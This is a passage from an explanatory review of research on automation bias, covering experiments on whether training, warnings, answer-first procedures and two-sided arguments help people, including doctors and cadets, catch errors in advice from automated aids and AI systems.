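By the second missed alarm, the students who had received only the warning did nearly as well as the exposed students, with 22% missing the fault compared with 18%. A single failure during real work had apparently taught them what the others had learned in training. But the first failure on the job may cause a plane crash or send an innocent person to jail.

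Reichenbach and colleagues provide the best evidence that exposure to errors reduces commission errors, which fell from nine of 44 students to two of 44. With only eleven errors, the difference is barely statistically significant. The number of correct diagnoses before the critical failure made no significant difference. If anything, students who had seen only five erred more often than those who had seen 20, so a long run of correct diagnoses did not by itself make them careless.

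Exposure also affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust in the aid. Their trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as it recovered. Over two hours they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had not seen a failure, and took no longer to do so. Measuring only their trust would have suggested that the effect of exposure was wearing off.

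In similar simulations at the same laboratory, the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to about 75%. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since the groups were small, but details of the task and the students' preparation probably mattered too. The students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, who had to pass a test in diagnosing faults by hand, were at the low end even when they had not seen the machine fail. Being good at the task without the machine may protect people at least as well as knowing that the machine fails, but none of these experiments deliberately varied that skill.

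Failures in the simulation were also hard to overlook, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair until the student found the real fault. A recruiter who rejects a good applicant on an AI's advice will probably never find out. Using an imperfect system for years would not reliably give people in such jobs this feedback, so training them through exposure to errors would need somebody to collect cases with known answers and tell trainees what they had missed, as Bahner's experimenter did after each session.

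### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

In Berlin, students often made commission errors because they did not check the diagnosis. In the experiment with missed alarms, students who caught the final wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the readings needed to check the earlier diagnoses, while those who followed it had opened only 49%. But about one in five of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

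Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them remembered the flow of nitrogen as normal when it had been much too low, and the fourth could not recall how two readings compared. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

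The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In their explanation, students kept clicking through the readings but stopped paying attention to them, perhaps because the readings had always agreed with the aid before. Alternatively, the students may have taken in the readings and then misremembered them to fit the decision they had just made, as the pilots may have done with the engine fire. Questions asked after the decision cannot distinguish between these explanations. Four students are also very few to base a theory on, although the earlier experiments had found similar cases.

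An instruction to check more carefully would not have helped students who had already checked everything. A log would not have caught them either, because it would show that they had opened every reading. Similarly, software can record whether a reviewer opened the source document before approving an AI's summary of it, but to find out whether the reviewer took the document in, someone would have to ask what it said.

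Moray's argument that reliance can be sensible does not apply to these students, because they had already made the effort to look. They would have done no worse by accepting the diagnosis immediately.

### Training against other biases

Research on biases unrelated to automation has had better results. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, tested awareness training against belief perseverance, the tendency to hold on to a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Their 366 participants read a study suggesting that firefighters who take risks are better at their job, then learned that the study had never taken place. The analysis covers only the 251 participants who continued to lean towards the false conclusion.

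The researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions. One group read a short text that explained belief perseverance, illustrated it and warned against it. Another read three arguments for the opposite conclusion, that cautious firefighters do better. A third group had to come up with such arguments themselves. A control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The table shows opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means risk-taking makes no difference.

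| What people received | Opinion at the start | Opinion after learning the study was invented | Final opinion | Effect compared with control (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about belief perseverance | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for the opposite view | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 | 1.36 |
| A request to write such arguments | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 0.43 |
| Unrelated questionnaire | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 | n/a |

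The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so awareness training had a roughly medium effect. People who received it ended up 0.76 points from their original opinion, compared with 1.19 in the control group, so the training removed a little over a third of the bias. For comparison, the lesson in Skitka's student experiment had an effect of about 0.37 beyond that of the order to check, calculated from the averages in the NASA report.

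This is encouraging, but besides explaining a bias, the training text included a reminder that the study was invented and should therefore not influence anyone's opinion. The control group received no such reminder. Some of the improvement may have come from the reminder, or from participants realising which answer the researchers wanted. Siebert and Siebert also checked the effect size while still collecting data and then decided when to stop, which makes a chance result more likely. The difference between the training and control groups only narrowly passed their threshold for significance.

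Reading counter-arguments to a specific claim had about three times the effect of reading about belief perseverance in general, and it left people's beliefs close to where they had started. But somebody must write counter-arguments for each false claim, whereas one text about belief perseverance can be used for all of them. Siebert and Siebert recommend awareness training when effort has to be low.

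The comparison is less helpful for a reviewer of AI output than it looks, because participants knew before the training began that the study was false and only had to let go of a belief. A reviewer first has to find out which output is wrong, and nobody can supply counter-arguments to an unnoticed error.

Research on misinformation comes closer to that problem. In one experiment that Siebert and Siebert describe, Tully, Vraga and Bode showed people one of two kinds of tweet. One explained that personal views influence which news people choose and how they interpret it, and the other gave tips for recognising fake news. Only the tips made false claims seem less credible. The two kinds of tweet differ roughly as awareness training differs from AI-literacy training, so the result favours AI-literacy training. However, a short video on news literacy by some of the same researchers later failed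 to make people more resistant to misinformation.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang found that a specific warning, which used examples to explain how retracted information continues to influence people, worked better than a general warning that facts are not always checked before release. Even the specific warning only reduced the influence of the retracted information. Siebert and Siebert also point to studies in which advance warnings made people less willing to believe accurate information.

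Longer training has had some success with a broader range of biases. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen gave professional software developers a three-hour workshop on several cognitive biases and found that it reduced bias in their judgments. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) used a video or a computer game to reduce six biases, including confirmation bias and the bias blind spot. The game, which let players make biased decisions and then showed them what they had done, worked better than the video. It was more like the Berlin exposure to failures than like a lecture.

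These experiments are the strongest evidence that training about bias can help, and they count against the more pessimistic reading of the forensic surveys. People can apparently learn to correct for a bias they cannot feel. But the game taught rules for particular kinds of problem, such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis as well as for it. Automation bias may be harder to reduce through training, because following the machine is usually right and there is no equally simple rule for when not to follow it.

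### Does the training last, and does it carry over to other tasks?

Most of the experiments on automation tested people on the day they were trained. Skitka's students flew straight after hearing the lesson, and the Berlin students met the critical failures within a few hours of first experiencing one. Siebert and Siebert measured opinions immediately after people read the text. An organisation that trains its reviewers once a year needs effects that last for months, and these experiments provide no reason to expect them.

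Morewedge and colleagues' findings are more hopeful, because the improvement was still measurable two to three months later. However, the follow-up tests covered the same biases, so the questions may have reminded participants of the training. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) addressed that problem in an experiment with business students and other graduate students. The students took training against confirmation bias either before or after working on a business case in one of their courses, and did not know that the two were connected. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students who had already taken the training were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted the initial hypothesis.

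That result is the most relevant to whether a course can change how people work, because nothing in the case reminded the students of bias. One weakness is that course schedules, rather than random assignment, determined who trained first. The case was also a single exercise with a hidden right answer and plenty of time to think, whereas someone reviewing the two-hundredth AI output of the day mainly needs to stay attentive.

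Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) searched systematically for studies of whether the effects of training against biases last and transfer. They found a small number that tested people again after at least two weeks, mostly with good results. Hardly any tested transfer to a different kind of task or setting. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to expect such training to improve decisions in real life. Selective publication may also make retention look better than it is.

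The Berlin experiments also test whether training transfers, although nobody designed them to. Students who had learned to watch for missed alarms did not start to check diagnoses more carefully, even though the same aid gave both the alarms and the diagnoses, on the same screen and in the same afternoon. Training that does not carry over between two functions of one machine seems unlikely to carry over to a different machine. An organisation that relied on error-exposure training would therefore need to repeat it, with fresh examples, whenever an update changed the kinds of mistake its AI system makes.

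## Are people trained in AI less misled by its errors?

Doctors are a useful group for testing AI-literacy training because they can already diagnose patients without AI and have good reason to care whether the diagnosis is right.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a summer 2025 study of 44 doctors registered to practise in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

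Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual resources. A randomly chosen half of the doctors got recommendations without errors, while the rest got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, these errors were meant to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

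In AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), three physicians graded doctors' answers without knowing who had received which advice. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

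The average understates the effect because half of the cases in the flawed group came with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the other three cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. If the advice had no effect on participants who didn't read it, that gap was about 40 points among those who did.

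However, the 14-point gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. The trial cannot separate these effects because it compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without AI. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT on the three flawed cases would probably still have scored lower than one who had a correct recommendation to read.

The study also cannot show how well the course worked, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or they might have lost 30, so the training may have helped. The result does show that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training, which matters to any hospital planning to rely on a course alone.

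Measuring the effect of the course would take four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each getting either sound or flawed advice. Researchers would then check whether the gap between doctors given sound advice and those given flawed advice is smaller among the trained. The original trial planned for 50 doctors in order to detect a gap of 8 points, but detecting a course that shrank the gap by 8 points would take about 200.

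In 2026 Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported on a trial of 72 AI-trained doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Doctors who saw a changed display scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw ChatGPT's recommendations alone, so the training had left at least some room for improvement.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

In a reply to the first trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. On this view, doctors might have done just as badly with a mistaken note from a senior colleague, and the trial gives no reason to blame their errors on a special deference to machines.

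To settle whether an AI's errors mislead doctors more than a colleague's do, researchers could give doctors identical recommendations, some right and some wrong, and tell a random half that ChatGPT wrote them and the rest that a colleague did. If the wrong recommendations cause more errors when attributed to ChatGPT, the AI label itself makes doctors more likely to follow them. A third group given no recommendations would show how many errors doctors make unaided, and so how many the wrong recommendations add.

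Nobody seems to have done this with AI-trained doctors, but Kahn and colleagues did something similar in their aircraft experiment with West Point cadets and members of the public, describing the adviser as an AI in some rounds and as a human analyst in others. The cadets changed their answer 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the analyst. For the public, the rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results give the objection some support, but it is limited because the rates combine right and wrong advice, and a quick judgment about the shape of a wing is very different from a diagnosis.

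The reason a doctor believed a wrong recommendation matters for deciding what a course should teach, even though it makes no difference to the patient. If people are too ready to accept a well-written answer from anyone, lessons on how language models work address only part of the problem, and practice in checking claims may be more useful.

### What trained doctors gain

A companion trial included a comparison group without AI, which the previous trial lacked, but it had no planted errors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 doctors in Pakistan who had also been trained to use language models. Half were randomly assigned to use a model along with conventional resources, and the rest had only conventional resources. Those with the model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference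 of 27.5 points. Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case.

The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. So even after training, doctors didn't get the full benefit of the model, either because they overruled good answers or because they didn't ask for them in the right way.

The training may explain the gain, because an earlier American trial found almost none. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested doctors who had not taken a course of this kind. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Using the model therefore closed about an eighth of that gap for the American doctors, compared with about 70% for the trained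 doctors in Pakistan.

But the two trials differ in much more than training. The doctors in Pakistan scored far lower without AI, so they had more to gain from almost any advice. They may also have used a different model or worked with it differently. And because the model was better than the doctors in both trials, a doctor who copied its every answer would have done very well in either one. We would therefore expect a large gain from AI whether doctors used it skillfully or simply deferred to it.

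The first trial had no group working without AI, but the companion trial allows a rough comparison. If doctors in the flawed group scored 84.9% on the cases with good advice, they must have averaged about 62% on the three cases with errors. That is well above the 42.6% that trained doctors in the companion trial scored without AI. The participants were different and the cases may have been too, so it would be rash to conclude that flawed advice helped. But a flawed recommendation might still contain useful points about tests or alternative diagnoses, and the 14-point gap doesn't show whether those doctors would have done better without ChatGPT.

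### Why were the cadets harder to mislead?

The most encouraging evidence for training is that West Point cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI less than half as often as the public did. The percentages given earlier, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that in rounds with wrong advice, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

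West Point teaches every cadet something about working with AI. Kahn and colleagues think this and the cadets' wider training in high-stakes decisions probably helped, but they concede that their study cannot prove it.

The study allows a partial check of whether a background in AI protected the cadets. It measured each person's background with a two-question quiz and questions about how much they had heard about AI, used it or written code. On a scale from 0 to 1, cadets averaged 0.41 and the public 0.25. If this background protected the cadets, people with more of it should have followed wrong advice less often, but they did not once the analysis accounted for whether they were cadets or members of the public.

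This is weak evidence against AI knowledge as the explanation. A two-question quiz is a crude measure, and only 14% of the cadets answered both questions correctly, so there may have been too few well-informed cadets to reveal a benefit. A course could also teach habits that a quiz wouldn't measure.

Skill at the task does not clearly explain the gap either. The cadets did much better in the practice rounds, but the gap remained after an adjustment for practice scores. Five rounds are a very rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only some of the influence of skill.

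The remaining possibility is that the cadets already differed from the public sample before anyone taught them about AI. West Point selects its students, and of the 529 whom the course director emailed, the results include only the 236 who chose to take part and finished the survey. People in the public sample came from nine countries and shared only their youth and some time at university. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that undergraduates who enjoyed thinking hard about problems relied on AI more appropriately, as did those with higher programming literacy, with a correlation of 0.37 for each trait. A competitive academy may well admit more people with such traits.

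A comparison based on profession shows a similar gap. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors answered 66% of the questions incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, while participants recruited online answered 75.5% incorrectly. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. So people who know a field can be harder to mislead even when they are not clearly better at the questions. A gap like the one at West Point could therefore have a cause other than a course on AI.

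In the aircraft study, cadets changed their minds less often than the public whether the adviser was an AI or a person, which looks more like general confidence in their own first answer than something they had learned about machines. But they also paid attention to the adviser's credentials. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as having undergone extensive testing and training, compared with 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit and probably a teachable one, but it could not help in this experiment because the researchers chose at random which advice was right.

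Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures are based on about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The figures therefore don't show whether the cadets could tell good advice from bad or were just less likely to change their answers.

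West Point could test the effect of AI training fairly easily. Cadets all take the same core courses, so the academy could randomly choose half of a class to study AI a term early, then give everyone the aircraft test before the other half starts the course.

### Do warnings help people tell good advice from bad?

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to see a warning about AI. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people deal with plausible but false AI answers. They concluded that general warnings, which are among the easiest remedies for an organisation to introduce, have the weakest and most mixed effects.

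The clearest negative result comes from *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), in which 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. They switched 15.9% of the time when a prominent warning accompanied the argument and 15.3% when it did not. The students were already reluctant to follow the AI, so the warning had little to reduce. The results are also compatible with a fairly large effect in either direction. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, none of the AI's advice was wrong. The trial therefore tests whether a warning makes people more suspicious of AI advice, but not whether it helps them tell good advice from bad.

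*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) is more favourable to warnings. With a standard warning, participants' accuracy was 81% rather than 64% when the AI's output contained a little false information, 69% rather than 56% when it contained a lot, and 97% rather than 100% when it contained none. The three-point loss could easily be chance. If it is real, and mistakes on accurate and inaccurate output are equally bad, the warning improves total accuracy only when fewer than about 85% of outputs are free of false information, or about 81% if the rest contain a lot of it. With a more reliable system, the warning would slightly reduce accuracy.

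*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most informative test, because it measured separately how people responded to right and wrong advice. The researchers recruited 400 online workers. About 100 got advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information because the AI might not know the full context, and about 100 others got the same advice without the disclaimer. Participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated quantities from pictures. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answer. The researchers arranged for half of the advice to be bad.

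The table covers cases where the person and the AI had disagreed. In the estimation task, good advice means advice that would have improved the person's estimate.

| Response to the advice | Good advice, no disclaimer | Good advice, disclaimer | Bad advice, no disclaimer | Bad advice, disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's answer to a logic question | 66% | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| Moved an estimate more than halfway to the AI's | 80% | 74% | 61% | 53% |
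| Adopted the AI's estimate almost completely | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% |

On the logic questions, people with the disclaimer followed less bad advice and, if anything, more good advice, as they would if they were better at telling the two apart. The ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed, each as a rate, rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. In the estimation task, people with the disclaimer followed both kinds of advice less. If following advice means moving more than halfway toward the AI's estimate, they rejected six more of every hundred pieces of good advice and eight more of every hundred pieces of bad advice. If rejecting good advice is as harmful as following bad advice, the disclaimer would do more harm than good once the AI had the better answer in more than about 57% of disagreements.

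So a one-sentence warning made people more discerning in one task and mostly more cautious in the other. The logic result is somewhat uncertain, because each person answered only two questions of each type and the researchers tested three different changes to the advice. The disclaimer did not significantly improve final accuracy in either task. Participants read it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people who saw it every day might learn to ignore it, as Skitka's students may have done with the word "Verify".

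### Do tutorials do better?

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the response a human would prefer, and in doing so learn how a model comes to produce false, biased or manipulative text. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to a video on the history of AI.

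All participants then used a chatbot that tried to influence them. It asked some for a donation to Save the Children, pressed others for money without giving a cause, and steered the rest towards a featured hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds of going along with the chatbot by 42%. The confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 66% reduction, so the effect could be trivial or large.

The chatbot's success rate fell in all three situations, including the request for a real charity, which suggests general resistance. The amounts paid weakly suggest a more selective effect. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the others did (about $72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause (about $43 compared with $61). But fewer people paid after the tutorial, and those who did may have differed from the payers in the other group. Giving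 in to a sales pitch is also different from accepting a wrong diagnosis, because there is no correct amount to donate.

Trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the tutorial as after the history video, so the tutorial did not work simply by lowering trust. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims it had generated. An organisation that judged its training by surveying trust could therefore overrate or underrate it.

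Specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people read short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. The descriptions helped them detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately across three kinds of task. This fits the earlier findings that tips for spotting fake news worked better than an explanation of bias, and that students in Berlin learned to check only the function they had seen fail. Such training requires someone to find out first where the system fails.

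*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial meant to correct people's mistaken beliefs about their own performance. Overall, the tutorial did not significantly change how well they relied on the AI. People who had overrated themselves improved afterwards, while those who had underrated themselves got worse.

He and colleagues interpret this as the tutorial helping one group and harming the other, but part of the pattern may not come from the tutorial. People who score unusually badly in a first set of tasks are more likely to have overrated themselves, and they tend to do better the next time because their low score was partly bad luck. Similarly, people who underrated themselves after an unusually good first set tend to do worse the next time because their high score was partly good luck.

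### Does training make people overconfident?

A course could backfire if it left people wrongly believing they could spot errors. Some of the doctors in Qazi's first trial may have checked less because of their 20 hours of instruction, but the trial cannot show whether any did.

In the tutorial experiment by Fan and colleagues, people who took the tutorial rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on a scale from 10 to 70, compared with 51.4 for those who watched the video. Some increase was justified, because they had learned something about language models. The experiment did not measure how well they could catch errors, so we can't tell whether the increase was too large.

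Bo and colleagues found that on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they were wrong about whether to follow the AI than when they were right. The disclaimer seems to have helped. Among people who saw it and followed the AI, confidence rose less after bad advice than after good advice. This was not true of people who followed the other versions of the advice. The disclaimer showed no such benefit on the estimation task.

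In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but nothing in their ratings suggested they knew whether it had helped. Because all the students heard the lecture, the study can't show whether it made them better at judging the AI's effect on their answers.

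People have some awareness of their own overreliance on AI. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, students' own sense of relying too much on AI had a correlation of 0.355 with how much they actually did so. That is higher than the surveys of forensic examiners might suggest, but self-assessment accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in overreliance between students.

No experiment seems to have randomly assigned AI-literacy training and then checked whether people overestimate their ability to catch errors. This check would be easy to add to a study that already includes seeded errors. The researchers would ask trained and untrained reviewers how many errors they thought they had caught, and compare their answers with the number they actually caught.

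## Which review procedures make people catch more AI errors?

Like a warning, a change in review procedure can make people reject correct output as well as errors, so its effect matters both when the AI is wrong and when it is right. If the AI is better at the task than the reviewer, the procedure also has to produce better results than simply accepting all of the AI's output.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

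When reviewers form their own answer before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer can't affect what they notice in the evidence, and they have something to compare it with.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two review procedures with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's diagnoses together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's and could change their answers. The researchers judged accuracy against the majority view of at least ten other radiologists. The table covers the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the majority view is most reliable.

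| Procedure | Radiologist right when the AI was right | Radiologist right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| Own diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered first seem to have made fewer errors when the AI was wrong but more when it was right, though chance could explain both differences. At these rates, answering first would reduce total errors only if the AI was right less than two thirds of the time. This AI was right 94% of the time across all findings. The two groups of radiologists were right 91% and 90% of the time, so both would have made fewer errors by accepting every AI verdict.

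The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis hardly used it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's.

The AI put a red triangle beside any finding that it rated at least 60% likely. Among radiologists who saw the triangles from the start, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at that threshold. Among those who answered first, it jumped by 11 points, even though they had made nearly all their decisions before seeing any triangles. Much of the jump therefore probably reflects differences between the findings, and the triangle itself may account for only about 13 points.

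The triangles also had more influence on minor findings. When the AI flagged a finding not critical to the animal's health, 76% of the radiologists' diagnoses agreed with it if they saw the flag at once, compared with 65% if they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, but the result is what Moray's defence of sensible reliance would predict, since the radiologists relied on the AI more when a mistake mattered less.

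The best-known experiment on making people think before they accept an AI's answer is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The 199 participants, all online workers, had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing functions.

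| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the other rows) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With the forcing designs, people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions, down from 64%. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 22 points with a forcing design, compared with 41 points when the suggestion appeared immediately. But people seem to have lost about five points of accuracy when the AI was right, so their overall accuracy was practically unchanged. If the AI had been right more than about 79% of the time, the same designs would have increased total errors.

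Everyone also scored far below the 75% they would have earned by accepting every AI suggestion. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, which suggests that organisations should not choose a review procedure based on reviewers' preferences.

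These two experiments are typical of the older research. Fogliato and colleagues describe one earlier experiment in which answering first slightly improved people's predictions and another in which it made no difference.

With newer AI, whether people answer before or after seeing its analysis still seems to matter little to overall accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start of each case or after writing their own answers. Doctors who used it from the start scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. The doctors who answered first had scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis. But doctors who used the AI from the start scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1 to 16).

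This result favours showing the AI first, but the trial did not include planted errors or report separate scores for cases where the AI was wrong. The AI alone scored 87% (90% according to the abstract), so a procedure that made doctors defer to it more would probably have produced higher scores. The trial therefore can't show which order is safer when the AI makes a serious mistake.

Forcing people to think may sometimes backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions the fatigue doctors develop when a system keeps interrupting them with alerts. Once people have learned to click through an extra step, it takes time without making them think.

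### Sticking to a wrong first answer

The main risk of having reviewers answer before they see the AI's output is that they will defend their answer because it is theirs. In an evaluation of AMIE, Google's diagnostic AI, doctors tended to stay close to the diagnoses they had listed before using it. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* suggests that this two-stage design may have strengthened the tendency and might partly explain why doctors using AMIE did less well than AMIE alone.

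People are less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants had given a different answer from the AI before seeing its prediction. When participants were least sure of their answer, they switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% when they were most sure. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so it doesn't seem to be just because people were right more often when they were confident. Confidence seems to have made them resist good advice as well as bad.

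A second source can make a wrong answer harder to correct if it agrees with that answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions and then saw answers from two AIs. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct advice 64.5% of the time. Teams that were better at answering questions were not reliably better at using the AIs. Some strong teams ignored good advice, and some weak teams accepted too much bad advice.

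The doctors in Everett's trial were more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. One possible reason is that the AI compared its assessment with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. A radiologist who sees only a red triangle learns that the AI disagrees but not why. However, the trial did not test the effect of the comparison separately, and diagnosing a written case differs in many ways from reading an X-ray.

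People can also contribute their own judgment without answering the whole question first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested two kinds of help on 122 questions that an AI was unsure about, only 46 of which it had answered correctly. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them more accurate when the AI was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. In the other design, people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers, and their accuracy did not depend in this way on whether the AI was right. This design keeps the AI from influencing their judgment and gives them no overall answer to defend, but someone has to divide the question into parts that people can answer separately.

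### Seeing arguments for both answers

Another way to weaken the influence of an AI's answer is to show reviewers the best case against it. This is relevant to research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on questions that few participants could answer unaided.

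In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants answered alone, then discussed the question with an OpenAI language model before giving a final answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Before the discussion, a random half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

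Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. Adopting all of the model's answers would have made them right 75% of the time. Those who read both arguments scored 73%, and those who did not scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the participants who did not read both arguments did significantly worse than the model alone.

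The arguments seem to have helped when the model was wrong. People who had read them moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Those questions were a quarter of the total, so if they accounted for the whole four-point difference between the groups, the gain on them would be 16 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They found no matching loss when the model was right. An earlier experiment by Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI systems as the judges, and there a similar debate also helped when the stronger AI was wrong but did harm when it was right.

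Even so, participants rarely caught the model's mistakes by questioning it. They correctly answered 72 (about 38%) of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model itself had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, ten people were right by accident or without learning anything useful from the model, one already knew the answer, and one broke the rules by looking it up. In the other 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the right answer from what it told them. They would have fewer contradictions to find if the model were more consistent.

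The group that read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their answers, probably because the others trusted a model that was right three times out of four.

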